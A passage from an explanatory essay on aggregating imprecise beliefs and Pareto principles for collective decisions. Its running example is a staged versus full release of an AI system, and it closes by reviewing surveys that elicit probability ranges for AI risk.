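To see why, suppose society gives Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. The original reform is then worth 80r − 60, which is positive when r is above 0.75, so society can find a plausible probability that favours the reform, as the dual principle requires. But consider a second reform that gives Ann 4 in state A and −6 in state B, and gives Bob −46 in state A and 44 in state B. Ann expects to gain 2 from it at r = 0.8, and Bob expects to gain 26 at r = 0.2, so again neither judges the status quo at least as good. With these weights, however, society loses 1 in either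 state, so it must judge the status quo better whatever its belief set.

The same construction rules out any pair of positive weights. It starts with two different plausible probabilities, one for each person, and gives each person a bet that is favorable at their own probability. The stakes are inversely proportional to the taste weights, so the bets cancel in society's sum. Adding a small sure loss for both people then makes the sum negative. The construction fails only if the two people have the same precise belief, which is why case (a) allows them to share influence.

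The condition on society's beliefs comes from a different bet. Suppose society gives the developer positive weight, but its range of probabilities that the system is flawed stops at 0.10, while the developer's goes up to 0.15. Under the bet, the developer gains 0.875 if the system is flawed and loses 0.125 if it is sound, so the bet is worth p − 0.125 to the developer, where p is the probability of a flaw. The public gets a tiny sure gain either way. Neither judges refusing the bet to be at least as good as accepting it, because accepting is better for the developer at p = 0.15 and always better for the public. Society expects a loss at every probability in its range, so it judges refusal better and violates the principle. To comply, society's range must extend at least as far as the developer's.

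The unambiguous Pareto principle has the opposite effect, since it requires society to be at least as certain as everyone whose tastes count. A society that accepts both principles can give weight to several people only if they share one precise belief. Otherwise it has to copy one person's tastes and belief set exactly.

### Limits on society's beliefs from below

Kurata and Nakamura respond by restricting the dual principle to common-taste acts, as Danan and colleagues did with the unambiguous one. Their second theorem assumes only that there are two outcomes that everybody ranks strictly in the same order. The restricted principle then holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its beliefs meet this condition:

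**For every combination (p₁, …, pₙ) with one distribution from each person's belief set, P₀ contains at least one weighted average of p₁, …, pₙ.**

The weights in the average may differ from one combination to the next. In the second example, Ann and Bob have the same tastes, and the reform gives each of them 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Ann's range for r is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. The reform is worth 100r − 70 to each of them. That is −10 at Ann's lowest value of r and −40 at Bob's highest, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo.

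The convex-hull rule allows society to use any probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, including 0.8 alone. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10, so society would approve a reform that Bob opposes and Ann is unsure about, although all three want the same outcome. The new condition prevents this. Because Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3 are one combination, society must include at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and the reform loses at all of them. Every other combination spans a wider interval that contains this one, so the same probability satisfies the condition for every combination. Society could even adopt 0.45 alone, which neither Ann nor Bob finds plausible.

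The proof follows the same idea. If both people doubt that f is as good as g, each has a plausible probability at which g does better. Because they have the same tastes, g also does better at any weighted average of those probabilities. Society's belief set contains at least one such average, so society shares the doubt. If the set contained none, the separation argument from the earlier proofs would produce an act that breaks the principle.

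The convex-hull rule therefore limits what society's belief set can include, and the dual rule limits what it can leave out. Society can always satisfy both, for instance by using the whole hull. When everyone has the same belief set, the two rules together require society to adopt exactly that set. The hull rule alone would let society settle on exactly 0.8 even if every member accepted the full range from 0.2 to 0.8.

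In the original release decision, society's range must stay within 0.01–0.30 and contain the whole overlap, 0.05–0.15. This settles part of the question the hull rule left open. At p = 0.15 both parties prefer staged release, so society may not judge full release at least as good as staged release, whatever the taste weights. It can no longer adopt p = 0.05 alone and favor full release because the developer's tastes count double.

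Full and staged release are not common-taste acts, but Kurata and Nakamura prove that the same rule also protects some doubts between people with different tastes. Each person must be able to choose a probability they find plausible, such that everyone, judging by their own tastes, prefers g to f at every probability chosen. The developer could choose 0.15 and the public 0.20, and both prefer staged release at both values. Ann and Bob's doubts about the status quo in the first example fail this test, because Bob loses from the reform at any probability Ann could choose.

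The rule is less restrictive when people disagree more. If the developer's range is 0.01–0.03 and the public's is 0.05–0.30, society's range only has to include one probability from 0.03 to 0.05, and society may adopt that probability as a precise belief. With equal taste weights, full release is better at 0.03 and staged release is better at 0.05, so the rule does not decide between them. But society cannot side with the public by adopting 0.20 alone. When the developer's and the public's ranges overlap at more than one probability, society cannot have a precise belief.

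### Doubts about tastes when the odds are known

People who know the odds can still be unsure of their own tastes. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call this indecisiveness in tastes and distinguish it from indecisiveness in beliefs. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), applies the dual principle to such people. Each person has a set of utility functions and judges one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

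Suppose everyone knows that a policy has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. The developer and the public both value waiting at 0 and success at 1. The developer values an accident somewhere between −15 and −5, and the public between −20 and −8. The policy is then worth −0.6 to 0.4 to the developer and −1.1 to 0.1 to the public, so neither judges it at least as good as waiting.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) had already studied the standard principle in this setting in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. Under this principle, each of society's utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each person, but society may leave combinations out. Society could therefore use only the mildest values, −5 and −8, and approve the policy.

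Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if there are two outcomes that every utility function ranks in the same strict order, the dual principle holds if and only if society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions in each combination of individual utility functions. Society's set must therefore contain a weighted sum for the combination of −15 and −20, and every such sum ranks the policy below waiting.

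No dictator is necessary here, even when people's tastes differ. If each person has a utility function that favours waiting, a weighted sum of those functions also favours waiting, because everyone uses the same odds. Ann's and Bob's doubts could not be combined this way because each relied on a different probability. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone's tastes count, since a society that copied one person's entire set of utility functions would satisfy it.

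Incomparability can conflict with the Pareto principle even when the odds are known. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider the rule that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, this rule is incompatible with a weak Pareto principle for people's prospects when values are incomparable.

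### What an abstention can mean

Kurata and Nakamura motivate their principle with elections, where many people express no judgement because they lack confidence. But people may abstain for other reasons, and the principle treats some of them very differently.

Someone who has no interest in the outcome may be indifferent between two policies. An indifferent person judges each policy at least as good as the other, so the dual principle no longer applies. If the developer and the public share a doubt about how to release an AI system, adding one bystander who doesn't care would mean that society no longer has to share that doubt. Doubt and indifference have opposite effects here, although either may lead someone to cast a blank ballot.

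*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) shows that poorly informed voters may prefer to abstain even when voting takes no effort or money. Their votes matter only when they change the result, and they might overturn a choice made by people who know more. These voters are leaving the decision to others, so it would be a mistake to count their abstention as an objection. The dual principle partly allows for this, because one person who judges f at least as good as g is enough to lift the restriction. But if the only informed voter has doubts, the uninformed voters add nothing to the case against f.

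Ignorance also does less harm under the restricted principle than one might expect. Suppose a third person knows nothing about the system and considers every p from 0 to 1 plausible. Society still only has to include the overlap of 0.05–0.15, because adding a third probability to a combination can only make that combination easier to satisfy. But the hull, which sets the upper limit on society's doubts, grows to cover everything from 0 to 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

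Experiments suggest that people can tell doubt from indifference. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could state a preference, report indifference or say that they did not know. In the main sample, 39 percent said at least once that they did not know, although this happened in only about 3 percent of comparisons. They took longest over these answers, so lack of interest seems an unlikely explanation.

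The doubts seemed to come more from tastes than from beliefs. Among participants who were unsure of the probability, 43 percent left at least one pair unranked, but so did 36 percent of those who were certain. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the method gave participants no proper incentive to answer truthfully. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wanted the prize, so only beliefs could be imprecise, and many choices still did not fit even very general models of complete preferences. Both kinds of doubt therefore seem to exist, and a consultation limited to probabilities would miss doubts about tastes.

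People may also have doubts they do not report. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 95 percent of participants reversed at least one strict preference when they faced the same comparison again and could not decline to choose. Some of these reversals may be errors, but they were most common in the comparisons that other participants most often left unranked.

Abstention alone is therefore too ambiguous to deserve the weight that the dual principle would give it. A considered statement that someone cannot rank two policies deserves that weight much more, at least when the doubts do not depend on conflicting tastes and beliefs. A consultation that used the principle would have to let people say that two policies are equally good, that they cannot rank them, or that they would rather leave the judgement to somebody better informed.

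## How can society choose when several policies remain undominated?

An available act is *undominated* if society strictly prefers no other available act to it. If the developer puts the probability of a flaw at 0.01–0.03 and the public puts it at 0.05–0.30, the convex-hull rule allows society to use every probability p from 0.01 to 0.30. With equal taste weights, full release is worth 14 − 150p to society, staged release is worth 9 − 19p, and waiting is worth 0. Staged release dominates waiting, but full and staged release are both undominated, so society needs another basis for choosing between them.

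### Finding the undominated policies

Comparing every pair of policies is laborious when there are thousands of them. A quicker method, from Danan and colleagues, is to find the policy with the highest expected social utility under each distribution in society's belief set. Full release is best when p is below about 0.038 and staged release is best above that, so waiting is never best.

Their first proposition states when this search finds the right acts:

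- An act that comes first at a distribution in the interior of the belief set is always undominated.
- If the available acts form a convex set, every undominated act comes first at some distribution in the belief set, though perhaps only on its boundary.
- If the set of acts is also polyhedral, which means that a finite number of linear inequalities define it, every undominated act comes first at some interior distribution. Searching the interior then finds all the undominated acts and no others.

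If staged release comes first at an interior value of p, no other act can dominate it. A dominating act would have to tie with staged release at that value and do better at another plausible value. The difference between their expected utilities is linear in p, so the act would then do worse than staged release on the other side of the tie. Society's range extends to both sides of an interior value, so it includes values where the act does worse.

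This argument fails at the boundary. A guaranteed payoff of 3.3 ties with staged release at p = 0.30, where both beat full release and waiting. But staged release is better at every lower p, so it dominates the guaranteed payoff.

Convexity matters because a policy can be undominated without being the best at any p. Suppose society could also release the system to everyone with some features switched off, and that this restricted release is worth 10.5 − 75p. Staged release is better when p is above about 0.027, and full release is better when p is below about 0.047. At least one of them therefore beats restricted release at every p, but neither does so throughout the range. The search would miss restricted release, even though society has no unambiguous reason to reject it.

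If society can choose by lottery, its options form a convex set and the problem disappears. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of full release and a 60 percent chance of staged release is worth 11 − 71.4p, which is more than the restricted release at every p. Lotteries over a finite list of policies form a polyhedral set, so the search is exact. However, every lottery between full and staged release is among the best options at p ≈ 0.038, where the two policies tie, so all these lotteries are undominated too. A regulator who would never use a lottery to decide the release of an AI system also can't use one to dismiss the restricted release.

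Options that vary smoothly can form a convex set that is not polyhedral. Suppose society chooses the share x of users who get access, and the expected utility is 10x − 5x² − 20px. The best share is then 1 − 2p, so the undominated shares run from 40 percent, which is best only at p = 0.30, to 98 percent, which is best only at p = 0.01. A search limited to values of p strictly between these two would miss both extreme shares.

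A wider belief set generally leaves more policies undominated. If society used only probabilities from 0.04 to 0.30, which the convex-hull rule permits, staged release would be the only one of the original three policies left undominated. But the Pareto principle behind that rule gives society no reason to narrow its range this way.

### Scoring policies between their worst and best cases

Society could instead keep its whole range and extend its incomplete ranking to a complete one. Danan and colleagues call a complete ranking a *completion* if it keeps every unambiguous preference and every strict preference between certain outcomes. Their second proposition shows that any completion that is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition must rank acts by a score of this form:

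**V(f) = α(f) · min E_p[u₀(f)] + (1 − α(f)) · max E_p[u₀(f)]**

The minimum and maximum are the worst and best expected utilities of the act f over society's belief set. The *caution coefficient* α(f), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight society puts on the worst case when it evaluates f.

The proof replaces each act with a guaranteed payoff of equal value. At every plausible p, staged release is at least as good as a guaranteed 3.3 and no better than a guaranteed 8.81. A completion must respect both comparisons, so by continuity society considers some guaranteed payoff between 3.3 and 8.81 exactly as good as staged release. If that payoff is 6, the caution coefficient for staged release is about 0.51. By transitivity, society can then compare any two acts by comparing their guaranteed equivalents.

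This result is less restrictive than it sounds, because the coefficient can differ from act to act. Society could give full release any score from −31 to 12.5 and staged release any score from 3.3 to 8.81, so consistency alone doesn't settle which should rank higher. It does rule out waiting, since every possible score for staged release is above zero.

Some ways of varying the coefficient don't produce a completion. Suppose a version of staged release includes needless paperwork that lowers its value by 1 in both states, to a range of 2.3 to 7.81. If society evaluated this version with no caution and the original with full caution, the scores would be 7.81 and 3.3, and society would choose the worse policy. Danan and colleagues therefore note that the scores must also respect all unambiguous preferences.

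A constant coefficient avoids this problem, because an act that is better at every p has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951. It gives full release a score of 12.5 − 43.5α and staged release a score of 8.81 − 5.51α. Full release wins only if α is below about 0.097, so society would have to put more than 90 percent of the weight on the best case. Counting the developer's utility double raises the threshold only to about 0.147.

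### Worst cases, single probabilities and defaults

The choice between the two forms of release depends on what society adds to its belief set and taste weights:

| How society chooses | Full release | Staged release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (α = 1) | −31 | 3.3 | Staged release |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | −9.25 | 6.06 | Staged release |
| Best case (α = 0) | 12.5 | 8.81 | Full release |
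| Single probability, p = 0.02 | 11 | 8.62 | Full release |
| Single probability, p = 0.10 | −1 | 7.1 | Staged release |
| Stay with waiting unless an alternative is clearly better | – | – | Staged release |
| Stay with an existing full release unless an alternative is clearly better | – | – | Full release |

Danan and colleagues liken the worst-case rule to the precautionary principle. The rule adds an attitude to doubt that was not part of the parties' agreements. It also gives the most pessimistic person a great deal of power. If one more person with a positive taste weight and no stake in the outcome considered p = 0.50 plausible, society's hull would extend to 0.50, where staged release is worth −0.5. The worst-case rule would then choose waiting, although the developer and the public are both sure that staged release is better.

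Adopting a single probability adds a belief instead of an attitude. For full and staged release, the two approaches differ only in presentation, because both policies get worse as p rises. A constant caution coefficient α gives the same scores as the single probability 0.01 + 0.29α, so the threshold of 0.097 for α corresponds to 0.038 for p.

The two approaches can lead to different choices once some policies do better when the system is flawed. Suppose society can add an emergency response fund to any policy, and the fund is worth 20p − 2. With a single probability, the fund is worthwhile if p is above 0.10, whatever else society does. Under the worst-case rule, its value depends on the policy it is added to. If society waits, the fund's worst case is a loss of 1.8, so society rejects it. If society chooses staged release, adding the fund makes the total 7 + p and raises the worst case from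 3.3 to 7.01. Hedging therefore has value in itself under the worst-case rule but not under a single probability.

A default to the status quo, like the inertia Bewley assumed, requires less than either. Society keeps its current policy unless another is better at every plausible p. If the current policy is waiting, society moves to staged release, which meets that test, rather than full release, which might be worse than waiting. But if the developer has already released the system to everyone, society keeps the full release, since staged release would be worse by 3.69 at p = 0.01. The same beliefs and tastes therefore lead to different policies depending on whether the developer acts before society chooses, which gives a developer who expects this rule a reason to release early.

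The default also does not rank two alternatives that are both better than the status quo. If society's range were 0.01 to 0.08, full and staged release would both be better than waiting at every value in that range, but neither would be better than the other at every value.

People have their own attitudes to doubt, so society's completed ranking may conflict with their rankings even when everyone has the same belief set. Danan and colleagues cite several proofs that society cannot in general respect all the unanimous preferences of people with different tastes and complete, ambiguity-sensitive rankings. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8, and both use the worst-case rule. A prize worth 1 goes to Ann in state A and to Bob otherwise. Each values this at 0.2, so both would prefer that each of them get a guaranteed 0.3. But the prize gives them a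 total of 1 whatever happens, and the guarantee gives them only 0.6, so a society that adds up their utilities prefers the prize, however cautious it is.

Danan and colleagues avoid this conflict by applying their principles only to the part of each person's ranking that holds under every belief in that person's set. Their theorems then still hold, but how cautious individuals are no longer affects how cautious society must be. Suppose the developer and the public both accepted the whole range from 0.01 to 0.30 and both used the worst-case rule. Each would choose staged release, but society could still use the best case and choose full release, because neither party's preference for staged release holds at p = 0.01.

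### A Pareto criterion with caution built in

In *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, Li (2022) builds caution into the Pareto condition itself. The planner starts with everyone's utility functions and a set of reasonable probability distributions. Under the *obvious belief-free Pareto criterion*, the planner must judge policy f at least as good as policy g if there is one reasonable distribution under which g gives each person no more expected utility than the least they would get from f under any reasonable distribution. If g gives everyone strictly less in this comparison, the planner must strictly prefer f.

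This criterion settles the choice between full and staged release when the reasonable range for p is 0.01 to 0.30. At p = 0.30, full release is worth −5 to the developer and −26 to the public. Staged release is worth at least 3 to the developer and 0.3 to the public at every p in the range. The planner must therefore prefer staged release, whatever the taste weights.

Li proves that any planner who respects the criterion is averse to ambiguity, like people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. Bets on whether the system is flawed show how strong the aversion is. The planner must prefer a known 2 percent chance of a prize that everyone wants to winning it if the system is flawed, because the chance of a flaw might be only 1 percent. The planner must also prefer a known 71 percent chance of the prize to winning it if the system is sound, because the chance that it is sound might be only 70 percent.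 No single probability of a flaw is consistent with both preferences, since the first requires it to be at most 2 percent and the second requires it to be at least 29 percent.

The criterion requires much more than respect for agreement, although Li describes it as minimal guidance. The developer, whose range stops at 0.03, is sure that full release is better than staged release. The planner overrides that preference by evaluating the developer's interests at probabilities the developer rejects. This is reasonable if the public's figures rest on evidence, since a person's interests don't depend on that person's forecast. It is less reasonable if anyone can extend the range by naming a high number. The criterion takes the set of reasonable distributions as given, and Li mentions expert advice and the intersection or union of people's belief sets as possible sources.

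Li's main theorem applies to planners who already use the worst-case rule. Such a planner respects the criterion if and only if the social utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions and the planner's belief set is exactly the reasonable set. But under the convex-hull rule, society may use any closed, convex part of the hull.

The planner must consider every reasonable value of p and no others. If the planner ignored values above 0.20, a bet that the system is sound would appear to win with a probability of at least 0.80, and the planner would prefer it to a known chance of 0.75. The criterion requires the opposite, because the bet's chance could reasonably be as low as 0.70. If the planner instead added p = 0.40, the bet's worst-case chance would fall to 0.60, and the planner would prefer a known chance of 0.65, even though the bet's chance is at least 0.70 at every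 reasonable p.

The theorem doesn't show that caution must take the worst-case form. Li gives an example of a planner who averages over two beliefs, with a penalty for variation between them, and satisfies the criterion in the cases considered. Alon and Gayer earlier obtained the same result for worst-case planners and individuals with precise beliefs, using two Pareto conditions and a separate axiom of ambiguity avoidance. Li's single condition implies all three of theirs, but a planner with only a few possible states can satisfy theirs and violate Li's. Li also treats beliefs anonymously, so the planner doesn't need to know who holds which.

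### When the planner fears that everyone's model is wrong

So far the planner has assumed that the true probability lies somewhere in society's belief set. Mudekereza opens by asking how a policymaker should regulate AI when experts disagree about it. Some expect advances in medicine, while others fear job losses, violations of privacy or human extinction. The planner in the model worries that all the experts' beliefs are misspecified, meaning that the truth lies outside every one of them.

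This planner gives a policy f the score

**V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u₀(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }**

Here Q is society's belief set, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. We can imagine an adversary who picks the most damaging distribution p, inside or outside Q, but is penalized for moving away from Q. The positive number λ sets the size of the penalty. A small λ represents a strong fear of misspecification, and as λ grows without limit, the score approaches the ordinary worst-case score.

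Suppose Q contains only p = 0.01 and λ is 50. If the planner had no concern that p might be wrong, full release would win, with an expected utility of 12.5 against 8.81 for staged release. For full release, the adversary would raise the probability of a flaw to about 0.17, which lowers expected utility to −11.3. Adding back the penalty of 16.6 gives a score of about 5.3. A flaw does much less damage under staged release, so the adversary would raise the probability only to about 0.015, for a score of about 8.8. The planner therefore chooses staged release even when starting from the developer's most optimistic figure.

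The surprising result comes from how the planner chooses Q. Mudekereza assumes that the planner may use any closed, convex part of the hull and picks the one that gives the best available policy the highest score. The argument then has two steps:

1. A larger belief set gives the adversary more places to start from without a penalty, so it can only lower the score. A single distribution therefore does at least as well as any set that contains it.
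2. The score is a convex function of that single distribution. At a weighted average of two beliefs, it is no higher than the same weighted average of the two scores, so at least one of the original beliefs does as well as the average.

The planner therefore ends up with one distribution from one person's belief set. The inequalities allow ties, so a larger set might do equally well, but never better. Everyone's tastes can still count, but Mudekereza describes the person who supplies the distribution as a dictator over probabilities.

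In the release decision with λ = 50, the highest available score is about 8.8 if the planner adopts p = 0.01 and about 2.5 if the planner adopts p = 0.30. The planner therefore adopts 0.01, the most optimistic belief that anybody holds, despite fearing that everybody is wrong.

This suggests that the dictatorship comes more from the selection rule than from the fear of error. Mudekereza notes that under this rule an ordinary worst-case planner would also choose a single belief, while a planner who looks only at best cases would keep the whole hull. In the release decision, a worst-case planner who has to use the whole hull chooses staged release. If the same planner can choose which beliefs to take seriously, they perversely choose p = 0.01 and full release, with a score of 12.5. Selecting beliefs this way is wishful thinking, because how good a policy looks under a belief is no evidence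 that the belief is true.

Mudekereza argues that forcing the planner to use the whole hull does not restore aggregation. Weighted averages of people's beliefs never affect the score, because the adversary always does at least as well by starting from an individual's belief. But this result is much weaker than dictatorship, since both parties' beliefs still affect the ranking. Full release is judged from the public's figure, p = 0.30, and the emergency response fund from the developer's, p = 0.01.

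Mudekereza restores averaging by using the intersection rule and assuming that each person's belief set contains all the distributions within some relative entropy of a best estimate. The intersection rule requires diverse tastes and a shared belief. If the planner has to use the whole intersection, they score each policy under a weighted combination of the best estimates. The weights can change with the policy unless the intersection contains only one distribution.

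Mudekereza regards the changing weights as a lack of robustness. They also make hedging worthwhile, since a cautious planner must look for different dangers in different policies. In any case, this remedy cannot be used in the release decision, because the developer's and the public's ranges no longer overlap.

Mudekereza extends the dictatorship result from relative entropy to other penalties that are convex in q, including several standard statistical distances. The result depends on letting the planner choose the belief set, as an alternative derivation in an appendix shows. In that derivation, everyone has the same tastes and the same fear of misspecification, and each person starts from one best estimate. The planner must accept an uncertain policy over a certain outcome if everyone does, and must reject it if anyone strictly prefers the certain outcome. These axioms imply that the planner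 uses the hull of all the best estimates and gives each policy the lowest score that any individual gives it, so no single person's belief decides every case.

The dual rule in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* would also restrict the planner, but only slightly when the parties' ranges are separate. The planner could no longer adopt 0.01 alone but could still adopt 0.03. At 0.03, a planner with no fear of misspecification would choose full release by 9.5 to 8.43.

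## Do beliefs about AI risk overlap enough for the rule to work?

The intersection rule can give weight to everyone's tastes only if all their probability ranges overlap. The developer's and the public's ranges were invented. To learn whether real ranges overlap, researchers would have to describe one event precisely, set a date for it, and ask each person for the lowest and highest probability they find plausible.

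Most surveys about AI risk instead ask each person for a single number and report how much the numbers vary. This doesn't reveal anyone's belief set, the range of probabilities that person considers plausible. Suppose half of a panel is certain that a risk is 1 percent and the other half is certain that it is 20 percent. The answers spread from 1 to 20 percent, but nobody considers 5 percent plausible, and the two halves have no probability in common. In another panel, everybody might consider anything from 1 to 20 percent plausible and answer 8 percent when asked for one number. Their answers would not vary, even though every member is very unsure.

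### Serious harm in the coming decades

The best recent comparison of experts with the public is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a panel survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among AI experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 35 percent among the public.

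*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study from late 2025 that asked a larger group of experts about a shorter period. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Assuming that governments and companies added no further safeguards, the experts on average gave a 21.5 percent chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities like deception and weapons design. They gave at least 10 percent to 18 of the 24 risks.

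Saeri and colleagues report a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around the average answer of 21.5 percent. This interval is not a belief set, because with four times as many experts it would be roughly half as wide, even if each expert were as unsure as before.

The figures also make the event seem more definite than it is. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study, also counts global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that two experts who both answer 20 percent may be thinking of different disasters.

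The two expert panels answered different questions, so we can't tell how much they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts gave a one in four chance that the harmful event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent, that implies roughly 15 percent by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, although their threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Their broader definition of harm may explain the difference, and so may their use of averages instead of medians, since a few very high answers can pull up an average.

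### Extinction and global catastrophe

Disagreement about human extinction is much larger in relative terms. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) summarises the results for extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and three quarters of superforecasters gave 1 percent or less.

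For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 forecasters and experts from opposite ends of the dispute. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the gap, because if it did, so much exposure to opposing arguments would have changed people's beliefs more. The earlier tournament had also changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

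The Institute found that part of the dispute is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) explains that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So two people whose beliefs about the years before 2100 are incompatible can still have compatible beliefs about a longer period.

The 2026 survey shows that much also depends on how fast AI improves. It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years:

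| Speed of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can use these median expert answers to build a range for an individual. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100, thinks slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a chance of anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. If r is that chance, the overall risk is 2 + 8r percent, so this person's range runs from 2.8 to 6.8 percent. Another person could accept the same conditional figures but have a range that doesn't overlap, only because they expect faster progress. The two would then disagree about how fast the technology will progress, which both can observe over the next few years, so new evidence could bring their ranges together long before 2100.

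Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures than the superforecasters did, but they show even less about how uncertain any one person is. In October 2023, Korzekwa and co-authors at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigned researchers at random to one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

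The consistency across all three versions is some evidence that the wording did not create the result, but they share the same subject and audience. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, and he refused. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

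### How to ask for a range

People will state ranges if a survey lets them. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2019) tested this in a 2016 survey of Americans aged 50 or over who did not have dementia. Interviewers first asked for the percent chance that the person would develop dementia, then whether the answer was exact or rounded. Anyone who said they had rounded could then give either an exact number or a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

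Of the 1,255 people whose answers the economists analysed, 49.2 percent had a precise probability and 46.5 percent had a range. Only 6.5 percent of the whole sample had volunteered a range when first asked. An ordinary survey would therefore have made nearly all of these people appear to have precise beliefs.

The median range was 20 percentage points wide. One tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide, so some people were saying little more than that they didn't know. Doubt about one question also made people less precise about others. Far fewer people gave ranges for their chance of needing long-term care once the interviewer asked them to imagine knowing whether they would get dementia. People might likewise give more precise answers to questions about AI if those questions specified the speed of progress.

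The first answer was a poor guide to the range, since about 30 percent of the people with imprecise beliefs gave a range that excluded it. People who answered 50 percent were hardly more likely than others to state a range, so that answer did not usually mean "no idea". Among those who answered zero, 73 percent said they meant exactly zero. If the same held for extinction by AI, the intersection rule would require society to rule out extinction completely or ignore the tastes of everyone who rules it out.

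The closest work on AI concerns cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI system that could solve certain security puzzles. The experts gave single numbers and disagreed widely. The researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misread the question, so some of the apparent disagreement about risk came from different interpretations of the wording.

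A later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), did collect individual ranges. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Under the procedure, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out, each expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.

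The confidence figure matters because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose one expert is 50 percent confident that a probability lies between 10 and 20 percent, and another is 90 percent confident that it lies between 25 and 40 percent. Their ranges do not overlap, but the first expert gives even odds that the true figure is outside the stated range, so we cannot conclude that this expert rules out 30 percent. To test for overlap, researchers would have to ask everyone for ranges at the same confidence level, and a higher level would generally make overlap more likely.

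Murray, Quarks and colleagues wanted an estimate of total risk, so they did not need such a test. They turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution and drew random samples from all the distributions. This usefully shows the panel's overall uncertainty, but it replaces each range with a single distribution. Other forecasts that look like ranges have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and experts gave a one in four chance of $93 billion or more. A person can be this uncertain about the losses and still give every possible loss a precise probability.

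No published survey appears to have asked people for probability ranges for human extinction caused by AI. Adding the dementia survey's follow-up questions to an existing panel would be easy, but getting careful answers from experts would be harder. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to the cost of formal elicitation and a shortage of experts who understand both AI and the area in which it might do harm.

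Some of those participants wanted to test whether AI systems could stand in for the experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried this and found that simulated experts were less uncertain than human ones, especially about more capable systems. This would seriously distort the intersection rule's results, because ranges that are too narrow may not overlap even when those of the people they are supposed to represent do.

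Paying people for accuracy does not solve the problem either. Ordinary scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting their true probability, but someone who finds everything from 1 to 15 percent plausible has no single probability to report. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) therefore adapts scoring rules to sets of probabilities, but no scheme could pay forecasters after human extinction.

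### How wide would the ranges have to be?

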